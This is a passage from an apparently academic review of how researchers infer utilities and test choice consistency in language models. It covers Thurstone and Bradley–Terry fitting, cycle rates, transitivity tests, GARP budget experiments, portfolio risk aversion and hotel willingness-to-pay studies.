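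To infer from a model's choices how heavily it weights each error, one needs to know the probabilities it assigned. In this one case, the same percentages would fit a model that put the chance of illness at 40% and weighted a missed illness only 1.1 times as heavily as a false alarm, rather than the original 3 times. Yamin and colleagues therefore ask for the probability separately. The inferred weights are then only as good as the stated probability, although the researchers report that asking for it in other ways did not change the results significantly.

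The logit is well known to handle near-duplicate options poorly. If the menu offered two equally attractive ways of deferring instead of one, the formula would raise the total share of deferrals from 38% to 55%, although the model would have no more reason to defer. Two-option questions avoid this problem, which is a reason to prefer them when there are many options and some are alike.

### A fitting run, step by step

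Mazeika and colleagues repeat each forced choice between two outcomes, presenting them in both orders, and calculate the percentage of responses in favor of each outcome.

They cannot afford this for every pair, because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and ten samples in each order would take about 2.5 million answers. Smaller sets allow it. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which used 144 scenarios, covered all 10,296 pairs ten times each. For larger sets, Mazeika and colleagues use active sampling, in which earlier answers determine the next questions:

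1. Draw a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, ask about them, and fit Thurstone's model.
2. For every pair not yet asked about, compute how far apart the two fitted means are and how many comparisons the two outcomes have had in total.
3. Keep the pairs that rank low on both counts, meaning outcomes that look close together and that the model has seen little of. If too few pairs qualify, loosen the cutoffs, and if there are still too few, add random pairs.
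4. Ask about a batch of these pairs, add the answers to the data, and fit the model again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

Close pairs are informative because their answers are hard to predict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer about an evenly matched pair gives about 25 times as much information about the utility gap between its options as an answer about a pair where the model chooses the same option 99% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues report that this procedure predicts choices more accurately than random sampling with the same number of queries. They also describe an optional last step, which fills in unasked pairs with the fit's own confident predictions and refits. Those filled-in answers agree with the fitted scale by construction, so they shouldn't count as evidence that the model is consistent.

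Fitting is by maximum likelihood, which means finding the numbers that make the recorded answers most probable. For a single pair this just reproduces the percentage. If A beats B in 15 of 20 answers, the Bradley–Terry gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. With more pairs than options to adjust, the fit has to compromise. Suppose a model gives 20 answers for each of three pairs:

| Pair | Observed share | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
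|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 62% |
| B over C | 75% | 62% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |

Two gaps of 1.1 would imply that A is chosen over C 90% of the time, but the observed rate is 60%. Including that rate in the fit reduces both gaps to about 0.5, and the fitted scale then matches none of the three observed percentages.

Maximum likelihood also fails when an option wins every comparison, because raising that option's utility always makes the data more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. Wang and colleagues prevent this by penalizing large coefficients. The ranking stays the same, but the distance between an undefeated option and the rest then depends on the size of the penalty as well as on the answers.

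### What the numbers mean

As with the scale from gambles, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Doubling the means in the poverty and kayak example to 2.0 and 0.8 and multiplying the variances by four still gives $\Phi(0.6)$. An analyst has to choose a unit, usually by fixing the amount of noise. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets every option's standard deviation to 1. Yamin and colleagues fix the noise in their logit at 1 and interpret only the ratios between costs.

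A utility gap of 2 is therefore large compared with the randomness in the answers, and that randomness depends partly on software settings. In the simplest case, where the model chooses only between the two letters, halving the temperature doubles every Bradley–Terry gap without changing the model's weights. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between utilities at different temperatures. This means that the outcomes kept their relative positions, but the gaps could still have all grown or shrunk by the same factor, because a correlation ignores the unit of measurement.

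Even relative distances depend on the assumed curve. If a model splits 73% to 27% on one pair of options and 99.9% to 0.1% on another, the second utility gap is about five times the first in Thurstone's model with equal variances, and about seven times in Bradley and Terry's. The model's answers do little to settle which curve is right at the extremes, because asking it about the second pair twenty times will usually produce twenty identical answers.

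Comparing two options' scores also requires a chain of questions linking the options. Wang and colleagues compared question 1 in each category only with question 1 in the other categories, question 2 only with question 2, and so on, which left 20 separate groups. Raising every score in one group by 100 points would not change any predicted choice. They acknowledge that only the penalty links scores across groups, so they measure consistency only within groups.

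The hardest question is whether a utility scale fitted to noisy choices measures how much the chooser cares. An AI model may pick $11 over $10 every time but split 60 to 40 between a car and a year's free rent. A random utility model would then put the two sums of money further apart than the car and the rent. But a chooser can be consistent because a comparison is easy, even when little is at stake. Fitting a separate variance for each option helps a little, because low variance for both sums would allow a smaller utility gap between them. Distinguishing low noise from a large gap still requires evidence from other comparisons.

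The scale from choices between gambles, described in the previous section, can therefore differ from the scale fitted to noisy choices. Suppose a model picks the fall in poverty over the kayak 95% of the time, and the kayak over the fry cook job 95% of the time. If the job is set at 0 and the fall in poverty at 1, the Bradley–Terry scale puts the kayak at 0.5, while the model's choices between gambles might put it at 0.3. Both scales would match the model's ranking, and neither would be a mistake.

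Researchers can test whether a utility scale inferred from the noise in a model's choices matches one inferred from its choices between gambles. Mazeika and colleagues included gambles among the options, fitted a utility to each gamble, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the fitted utilities of its outcomes. The two values were closer in more capable models, which is evidence that the noise-based scale can partly substitute for a gamble-based one for those models, at least in hypothetical choices. Without this check, a study has no basis for using its fitted utilities to predict how a model will weigh risks.

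### How much a good fit is worth

Researchers commonly judge a fitted scale by its held-out accuracy, the share of choices not used in fitting that the fitted utilities predict correctly. Holding choices out is essential because a scale can closely fit even random choices. If a model chooses at random between each pair of three options, the best ranking still agrees with 92% of its choices on average, because a ranking can match two of the three choices even when they form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A).

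Tests of a fitted utility scale should hold out whole pairs rather than individual answers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) split the pairs into five equal groups, set aside every answer to the pairs in one group, fitted the remaining answers, and repeated this for each group. If they had set aside individual answers, other answers to the same question would have stayed in the fitting data, and predicting the held-out ones would have required little more than memorization.

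Accuracy also depends on what counts as a choice. No fit can correctly predict more than about 73% of single answers to a 73–27 pair. If the choice is instead the majority of twenty samples, it falls on the favored side about 98% of the time, so a fit that gets the direction right will score about 98%. Mazeika and colleagues convert percentages to a single winner before computing accuracy. This makes sense for testing a ranking, but it discards information about the distances between options. In the table above, the fitted scale would score 100%, since A beats B, B beats C and A beats C in both columns, even though every percentage is off by 13 points. Anyone who wants to use the distances should also report the error in the predicted percentages, as Chawla and colleagues do.

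*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) required a held-out accuracy of at least 85% before testing whether a model's utilities affect its work, and all 28 of its fits passed. Guessing would score 50%. A researcher can check that this chance level holds for a particular fitting procedure by using a shuffled-label baseline. The researcher keeps the same pairs, assigns the winners at random, reruns the whole fit, and repeats this many times. If accuracy on the shuffled data is well above 50%, information is leaking from the held-out pairs into the fit. Mazeika and colleagues used a random baseline to show that two arbitrary sets of utilities would not correlate highly with each other. This supports their claims of stability but doesn't provide a chance level for accuracy.

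The cycle rate is the share of sampled triples in which the choices are circular, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random choices give a rate of 25%. Position bias alone can raise a model's rate to that level, because if a researcher shows each pair once, in random order, a model that always picks the first option is in effect choosing at random. Wang and colleagues include this effect by computing cycle rates from raw choices, on the grounds that circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them.

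A cycle rate far below 25% can be easy to achieve, because many lists contain options that plainly differ in goodness. Almost any chooser will prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid impact. A program could sort 500 outcomes into ten equal grades from terrible to wonderful, always pick the outcome with the higher grade, and flip a coin when the grades match. It would produce cycles only when all three outcomes share a grade, which happens in about 1% of triples, and then only a quarter of the time. Its cycle rate would be 0.24%, and its held-out accuracy on random pairs would be about 95%. Mazeika and colleagues report cycle rates below 1% for their largest models, so that result alone is compatible with a model that has ten coarse grades and no finer ranking. Those grades would still be a real and stable preference, but they wouldn't support claims about small differences between neighboring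 outcomes.

Comparing against shuffled labels does not rule out the ten-grade program, which would easily beat that baseline. Sampling options that lie close together is a harder test. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* draws its triples from consecutive places in the fitted ranking, where the ten-grade program would choose at random nearly always. Active sampling also lowers accuracy, because a test set full of close pairs is much harder than a random one, so two studies with different test sets can report different accuracies for the same preferences. It would also help to score a crude baseline, such as a ranking by how pleasant each description sounds, and report how much the fitted utilities improve on it.

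### When one scale cannot explain the percentages

Cycles among single answers may be noise, so psychologists and economists state transitivity in terms of probabilities. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if a chooser picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least half the time. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) note in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that this condition holds exactly when some utility function gives the higher number to the option chosen more often in each pair.

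Weak stochastic transitivity is harder to satisfy with more options. Five options make ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns of majorities, of which only 120, or 12%, form a ranking. Song and colleagues gave ten Llama models hypothetical choices between simple gambles, in sets of five, with six ways of writing the probabilities and prizes. In 300 tests, they found substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity only once. They used a statistical test because an observed majority of 11 to 9 could easily be due to chance, and a few such majorities can form a cycle even when the underlying probabilities don't. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) addresses the same problem with another method.

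*Strong stochastic transitivity* also requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A is further from C than from B, so choosing between A and C should be at least as easy as choosing between A and B. The answers in the table satisfy the weak condition but violate the strong one, because A beats C only 60% of the time and the strong condition requires at least 75%. Every model that gives each option a fixed number and uses one increasing curve to turn the difference between two numbers into a probability satisfies the strong condition. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls this form linear stochastic transitivity, and the Bradley–Terry model has it.

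Chawla and colleagues used the strong condition to test whether one noisy ranking can explain models' choices. They gave seven open-weight models 50 items in each of four areas and asked which of two jokes was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. They averaged the shortfalls, such as the 15 points in the table, and compared the result with what a single ranking plus chance would produce. The observed average was too large in nearly all cases, even when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

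They conclude that no single ranking with random noise fits, and count Thurstone's model among those they have ruled out. That holds if every option has the same amount of noise, but not for the version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each option its own variance. If A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 3.9, A beats B 87% of the time but beats C only 69% of the time, because C's utility varies so much. This violates the strong condition even though the means rank the three options. Uneven noise may therefore explain some of the violations, but it can't explain them all. In one of their examples, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. No choice of variances can produce this cycle of majority choices. Separate variances can't explain the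 table either, because under Thurstone's model A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is less frequent.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and draws each answer from one of them. This reproduces the table exactly if the model ranks the options A, B, C in 60% of its answers, B, C, A in 15%, C, A, B in 15% and C, B, A in 10%. Voting theorists have known for centuries that a mixture of consistent rankings can even produce circular majorities, where most answers favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the held-out tests, a mixture of up to five rankings and some share of purely random answers predicted as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry scale in most cases. The largest improvements were on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

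Better prediction does not show that the separate rankings exist inside the model. Chawla and colleagues say that their components lack independent validation and that correlated noise could produce similar results. The mixture also reduced to a single ranking for Gemma 4 31B in three of the four areas, including the car dilemmas, so one scale can be a good summary even when a violation is statistically clear.

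Their factual questions give a reason to doubt that a fitted scale is evidence of values. Some of DeepSeek-R1 14B's fitted rankings of cities by population put Denver near the top, while the main one put it 41st out of 50. These rankings presumably didn't reflect a preference about Denver's size. The same equations fit the model's confused beliefs about population and its choices about whom to save, so high accuracy or a low cycle rate can't show whether a scale reflects beliefs or values.

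## Experiments with budgets, lotteries and prices

The budget problem, already a standard economic test of consistency, was among the first that economists tried on language models. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, 100 points to divide between two goods at prices that changed from question to question. Each run had 25 questions about one of four pairs of goods: two accounts, with an equal chance that either would be the one to pay out; money today and money in a month; money for the chooser and money for a stranger; or meat and tomatoes. There were 100 runs for each pair, for 10,000 answers in total. The choices were hypothetical, since the model did not receive the goods.

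Between 81 and 95 of every 100 runs satisfied GARP perfectly, and the average CCEI was at least 0.997 for every pair of goods. Chen and colleagues also gave the problems to 347 Americans, who did slightly worse.

The model did much worse when the researchers presented the choices differently. The standard version stated prices as "1 point = X units", and a second version stated the same prices as "Y points = 1 unit". In a third version, the model picked from a list of 11 options on the same budget line instead of dividing the points freely.

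| Goods | People, standard version | GPT-3.5, standard version | GPT-3.5, reversed prices | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky accounts | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

When the price wording was reversed, the model's purchases barely responded to price. With the standard wording, it bought less of whichever account was more expensive, and the rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity was −0.98. With the reversed wording, the correlation was −0.05, and for money split with a stranger it was positive, so the model tended to buy more of what cost more. Scores fell for both the model and people, but less for people. The model's scores did not fall when the temperature was raised or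 when it was told to answer as a child, an elderly person or someone with only an elementary education.

Of the simulated choosers who divided their points at random, 99.9% failed the test, and GPT-3.5 often failed it once the wording changed, so the budgets had enough power to detect inconsistent choices. But a program that applies one sensible formula to every question, such as the half-and-half rule described earlier, would pass with any number of budgets.

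### The same problems on newer models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), a separate team from the one behind *AI Revealed Preferences*, repeated the risk and stranger problems with four later models in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged between 0.994 and 1.000. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, averaged between 0.953 and 0.994, and Llama did worse than people on the risk problems.

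Putting all 25 questions into one prompt lowered the small models' scores, as did replacing the free division with 21 listed options, but neither change affected the larger GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. This suggests that GPT-3.5's trouble with listed options was a limitation of that model. Wang, Yao and colleagues did not test the reversed price wording, so their results don't show whether that weakness has also disappeared.

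In the standard version, a model saw the earlier questions and its answers with each new question, so it could stay consistent by copying whatever rule it had used before.

A model that chooses consistently can still make different choices when the prompt changes. In a second set of experiments, Wang, Yao and colleagues used games in which players share money, contribute to a common pot or take risks. Replacing an open question with a list of answers significantly changed the choices of all four models in about half of these games. Assigning personas, including occupations, also changed the choices in the games but did not change the CCEI in the budget problems.

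In contrast, Wen (2025) found, according to Andrews, that assigning a model a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. The findings may differ because of the models or how the prompts described the roles. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, because nobody should expect a model playing an economist to agree with the same model playing a biologist.

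Seror (2024) extended GARP tests to moral trade-offs. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as approximately stable moral preferences, as if an underlying utility function guided the choices. Andrews adds that the choices varied across models.

### Which axioms hold for portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ran a broader set of tests on twelve models available in June 2026. Seven were open-weight models, whose internal scores anyone can read. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All twelve had to answer immediately with a single letter, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length.

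Each question described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. One might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. The researchers scored six properties from 0 to 1.

| Property | What the model had to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the offered letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
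| Monotonicity | Favor a portfolio with both a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Avoid choosing in a circle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Split evenly between two copies of the same portfolio | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios after a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

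The first four mostly hold and the last two mostly fail. However, "completeness" here means only that the model printed a letter as instructed, which is a much weaker condition than the completeness axiom.

The transitivity scores are strong, but they have an unusual baseline of 0.5. Buchanan and Foster counted only triples in which the first two answers formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so a random chooser would complete the ranking half the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 0.857, which means that about one chain in seven ended in a cycle, such as choosing C over A. Buchanan and Foster also averaged each pair over both orders before scoring it, which removes cycles caused by position bias.

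That bias explains the reflexivity failures. When shown two identical portfolios, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o picked the same letter nearly every time. Buchanan and Foster point out that this costs nobody any money, because the portfolios are the same. The bias matters more when the options differ. Buchanan and Foster checked how often each open-weight model chose the same position after the two portfolios swapped places, which would mean that position had decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that required trading return against risk, and in 42% of those where the fitted utilities were equal. The 42% is less alarming than it looks, since choosing at random would give 50%, but the 14% is a problem for anyone who asks each question in only one order.

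The failures on irrelevant alternatives are harder to compare across models, because the measure depends on the size of each model's internal scores. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one extra unit of utility, roughly equal to a percentage point of return, raises a portfolio's internal score by 1.48 in Gemma 4 31B but by only 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma has the worst result on irrelevant alternatives, at 0.122, and Llama has the best, at 0.920, partly because Llama's internal scores never change much. If each average is treated as one typical comparison, the useless third portfolio shifted Gemma's odds about as much as 1.8 percentage points of return would, and Llama's about as much as 4.2 points, so this rough conversion reverses the order.

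### How averse to risk?

To measure risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster gave each portfolio the utility

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive $\beta$ means that the model gives up some return to avoid risk. All twelve models had a positive $\beta$, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

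These numbers imply different investments, even though they look small. Suppose one portfolio offers 12% with a standard deviation of 35%, and another offers 5% with a standard deviation of 15%. The formula ranks the riskier one higher when $\beta$ is below about 0.0063. Eight of the twelve models are below that threshold, and four, including GPT-4o and Ministral, are above it. Someone who delegated this decision without stating an attitude to risk would get a different portfolio depending on the model.

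Reformatting the question can change a model's estimated risk aversion, $\beta$. Buchanan and Foster reran the seven open-weight models with two other wordings, one of which was a compact layout with the numbers in a short list. In the compact layout, Llama 3.1 8B's $\beta$ fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, a factor of 60, which took it from the second most risk-averse of the seven to the least. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both new wordings. Gemma 4 31B's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across all three wordings. Its estimate is among the steadiest in the study, even though its position bias is among the worst.

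The formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' preferences on pairs that the researchers had picked to make $\beta$ easy to estimate, but only 48% to 71% on randomly drawn pairs. It therefore leaves much of what drives individual choices unexplained. For most models $\beta$ hardly changed between the two sets of pairs, so the estimate of average risk aversion still holds.

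Despite the similar name, none of this tests the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns mixing gambles. Buchanan and Foster's formula assumes that axiom, but it is hard to distinguish from a rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance $\sigma^2$ alone, which violates it. In their menus, $\mu^2$ is at most 324, while $\sigma^2$ goes up to 3,025, so the two rules rank most portfolios alike.

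Tak and colleagues (2026) tested the expected-utility axioms directly. According to Andrews, they found widespread violations of the axioms as a set, but far fewer when models reasoned at greater length before answering. They also found that models avoid gambles with unknown odds, as people often do. Andrews gives no separate violation rate for independence.

Even a low rate of violations on the common-ratio test would need careful interpretation. In the version described earlier, the riskier option has the higher average payoff in both questions, so a model that calculates average payoffs and picks the higher one will satisfy independence. A model that has learned from accounts of how people answer may switch between the questions as people do, which violates independence. The most informative result would be a model choosing the safer option in both questions across many sets of prizes,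 because neither calculating average payoffs nor copying the majority of people would produce that pattern.

### What a hotel view is worth

Reusens and colleagues applied a standard market-research method to a model acting as a travel assistant. They described 480 rooms in a Hong Kong hotel, which differed in price and six features, and paired them into 240 hypothetical choices. In the prompt, they told the model that the user relied on it to make every decision. They fitted a logit model to the assistant's choices and divided the weight on each feature by the weight on price. The result is the willingness to pay for that feature, which is the price increase in Hong Kong dollars that would exactly cancel its appeal.

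| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Minibar with alcohol | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone in the room | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The guests' figures come from Masiero and colleagues (2015). All three models valued the view less than the guests did, and valued club access and the right to cancel much more. Rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, so no pair differed by more than HK$1,600. Llama's figures for club access and cancellation are higher than that, which means they are linear extrapolations beyond the most it could have paid for any feature. They are better read as evidence that it valued these features highly than as prices.

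The table also leaves out four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Claude Haiku, which Reusens and colleagues tried but dropped because they gave no usable answer. These models often chose whichever room came first, and some of the fits implied that they liked paying more. The finding that language models have interpretable prices therefore applies to three of the seven models.

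The prompt described club access at more length than the other features, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut that clause, Llama's figure for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. They take this as a sign that longer descriptions carry undue weight, which a hotel could exploit. That may be right, but the cut also removed the information that the club includes breakfast and drinks, which a sensible guest would pay for. Replacing the clause with an equally long one that mentioned no benefits would separate the two explanations.

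Information about the user changed the figures far more. When Gemini was told that the user was a student traveling on a tight budget, it chose the cheaper room every time, so no trade-off could be estimated. When it was told that the user was on a business trip with the company paying for everything, its choices implied a value of HK$92,562 a night for club access. This figure is so high because price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices, and the estimate is calculated by dividing by the weight given to price. Adding three past choices in which the user took the more expensive room multiplied the value of club access by 6 to 10 across the three models.

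An assistant should give less weight to price when the user isn't paying, so these shifts are not signs of incoherence. But they cast doubt on whether the figures without user information reflect the model's own values. A model asked to choose for an unknown guest may be predicting what hotel guests like, in which case the prices reflect a belief about people.

### Arithmetic or preference?

A model might also choose consistently in these experiments because it recognizes a familiar type of exercise and works out the answer by formula. In that case, a high score reflects skill at such exercises and reveals no preference.

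The best evidence for this explanation is in the 2023 study, although Chen and colleagues do not draw the conclusion themselves. They fitted GPT-3.5's answers with a utility function that has, for all four pairs of goods, essentially the form

$$U(x,y) = \alpha x^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)y^{\rho}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on one of the two goods, and $\rho$ measures how readily the chooser gives up one good for the other. People's values varied with the goods. When dividing money between themselves and a stranger, they put a weight of 0.74 on their own. Their $\rho$ ranged from 0.33 for choices involving accounts or strangers to 0.98 for choices between money now and money later. The model's $\alpha$ was between 0.50 and 0.51 and its $\rho$ between 0.47 and 0.52 for every pair of goods, so it traded meat for tomatoes on almost the same terms as its own money for a stranger's.

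When both numbers are exactly one half, the best choice has a simple form. Maximizing $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ at prices $p_x$ and $p_y$ gives

$$\frac{x}{y} = \left(\frac{p_y}{p_x}\right)^2 \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{p_x x}{p_y y} = \frac{p_y}{p_x}$$

The second ratio compares the points spent on each good. It equals the ratio of the units that one point buys of each good, and the standard wording displays both of those numbers. If one point buys three units of meat or two of tomatoes, the formula puts 60 points into meat and 40 into tomatoes. A model that divided its points in proportion to the displayed numbers would match the fitted utility function, have a CCEI of 1 and respond strongly to prices, even if it had no preferences about meat or tomatoes.

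This would also explain why the model did so much worse with the reversed wording. There the larger number belongs to the more expensive good, so dividing points in proportion to the numbers means buying equal quantities whatever the prices. The correlation between price and quantity did fall to around zero for two of the four pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the model falls back on the midpoint when a problem is unfamiliar because phrases like "50-50 split" are common in writing about sharing. Neither habit fully explains the results, since always buying equal quantities and always spending equal amounts both satisfy GARP perfectly. To score 0.7, the model must have switched between rules or followed none.

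GPT-3.5 was probably applying a rule to the numbers, but not the textbook rule for maximizing expected payoff, which is to put every point in the account with the better rate when the two accounts are equally likely. The portfolio results are closer to a textbook formula. Finance courses teach students to score a portfolio as its expected return minus a multiple of its variance, which is nearly the formula that Buchanan and Foster fitted. A model that had learned this formula would always reject a portfolio with a lower expected return and a higher variance than the alternative, and it would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

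The textbook formula does not supply the multiple, which depends on how much the investor minds risk, so a model's own preference could show there. The fitted values differ between models, which is evidence for a preference. But they also differ between wordings of the same question, and for Llama 3.1 8B they vary more across wordings than across the whole range of models. I'd call Gemma 4's steady value a default attitude to risk, at least for portfolios in this format, but not Llama's.

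Tak and colleagues found that giving a model room to reason made its choices more consistent. This is what we would expect if consistency comes from calculation, but people who think longer also tend to express their preferences more consistently, so the result also fits the explanation that the model has stable preferences. Buchanan and Foster asked four small open-weight models to explain themselves before choosing. Position bias grew in all four and reversed direction in one, while estimated risk aversion rose in two and fell in the other two. At least in models this small, written reasoning did not reveal a steadier attitude to risk than quick answers did.

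Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model by rewarding accurate forecasts and found that its probabilities also contradicted one another less often, although they had not trained for that. Beliefs can thus become more consistent as a by-product of getting better at a task. The same could happen with choices, in which case a rise in consistency from one generation of models to the next would be weak evidence that the models had acquired goals.

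### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews proposes making consistency a training target. A program would generate budget problems, put them to the model and compute the CCEI of its answers. It would then penalize the model by one minus that score, so perfectly consistent answers would receive no penalty. The procedure needs no human judgments or correct answers, so it is cheap to run on a large scale. The program would also vary the wording, for example by giving prices as "points per unit", and penalize the model if its answers changed. A second model could look for problems that the first is likely to answer inconsistently.

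Andrews reports no training run, but in closely related work Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B toward a chosen $\beta$, with added penalties for favoring an option because of its position, choosing in circles and reacting to a useless third option. The $\beta$ estimated from the retrained model's choices was 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045, and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk. Reflexivity rose from 0.84 to about 0.99 in both versions.

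Improving consistency with one axiom could reduce consistency with another. Before the researchers added most of the penalties, the version with the higher target scored 0.999 on transitivity and 0.587 on independence of irrelevant alternatives. The full set of penalties raised the independence score to 0.800 but lowered the transitivity score to 0.958, meaning that five of 120 preference chains were now circular.

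Consistency is usually treated as evidence of a stable aim because a model without one would be unlikely to pass the test. A model trained with a CCEI penalty, however, passes because of the penalty. It could satisfy the penalty completely with a fixed rule for splitting points, which may be easier to learn than a considered view of every good. Andrews accepts that the penalty does not determine the model's objective, and says that a model satisfying every axiom could have terrible values. The training might still give developers some protection against money pumps, but researchers could no longer use consistency as evidence of a stable aim unless they tested kinds of choice that the training had not covered. Buchanan and Foster tested their retrained models on new portfolios, but not on whether a model trained to be risk-averse in its investments would also pay more for a hotel room it could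 cancel.

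## Experiments with forced choices between outcomes

A model can often choose consistently between budgets, portfolios and hotel rooms by doing arithmetic on the numbers in the question. Mazeika and colleagues picked outcomes that are harder to compare this way. Besides the kayak and the fall in poverty, their 500 descriptions include other outcomes that no textbook formula ranks against one another, such as a new species in the Amazon, a rise in interest rates, six hours spent helping an author edit a novel, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs.

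The researchers told each model that the two options "describe observations about the state of the world" and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" All the choices were hypothetical. For each model, they used about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, collected ten answers per pair in each order, and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers. By their count, they tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. None is more recent than 2024, so the results describe models now several generations old.

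### Consistency and capability

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. In the version published at NeurIPS later in 2025, they report that models with higher scores were more decisive (a correlation of 0.87) and had utilities that better predicted held-out choices (0.76). These models' preferences also formed cycles less often (−0.79, using the logarithm of the cycle rate), and the cycle rate fell below 1% in the largest models.

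The published version adds a baseline that prints "A" or "B" at random. The last column of the table below, which is not from the study, gives the expected scores of a program like the earlier one, but sorting outcomes into six coarse grades instead of ten.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers | Six-grade program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the favored outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% | 93% |
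| Held-out accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% | 92% |
| Cycle rate | 2.5% | 33% | under 1% |

GPT-4o's choices are very far from random, but it doesn't clearly beat the six-grade program on any of these measures. Its cycle rate is also above the 1% figure, although it was one of the most capable models in the study. The random chooser's 33% is odd too, since coin flips should produce cycles 25% of the time. The researchers may have counted some ties as cycles. If so, their rates can't be compared directly with those of other studies.

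GPT-4o may rank outcomes more finely than six grades, but these results don't establish how much more finely. Exchange rates between lives depend on those finer distinctions.

A newer model seems to make finer distinctions, at least on one topic. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, GPT-5.1 chose between 144 classroom scenarios, three for each of 48 teaching principles. One scenario followed the principle, one was neutral and one contradicted it. A program that saw only those three grades would get 83% of pairs right and make circular choices in about 3% of triples. GPT-5.1's fitted utilities matched 92.79% of its choices, and only 0.22% of the sampled triples were circular. Its rankings were also consistent where a panel of human experts disagreed. For example, it favored emotionally responsive teaching, whereas only one of 17 experts wanted an AI to provide emotional support directly.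 Eight wanted it to refer the student to a person, and the other eight said it depended on the context.

### Looking for utilities in the activations

When a model reads a description, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Mazeika and colleagues showed open-weight models one outcome at a time and fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the outcome's mean utility and variance. The probe's utilities predicted the choices of small models such as Llama 3.2 1B little better than chance, but they predicted the choices of large models almost as accurately as utilities fitted directly to those choices.

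A large model's activations therefore contain information about how it will rank an outcome before it processes the alternative. This supports the study, because it suggests that the model does not form a new ranking for each pair. The contrast with small models is less informative, because their choices follow a single scale less closely and so leave less of one for a probe to find.

A probe can also succeed without finding anything that drives the choices. A model that predicts text needs to track whether an event is welcome or terrible, since this affects what people will write next. A probe could pick up that information. Researchers could test this by shifting the activations along the direction the probe identifies and checking whether the model's choices change accordingly.

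### Lotteries, means to an end and free text

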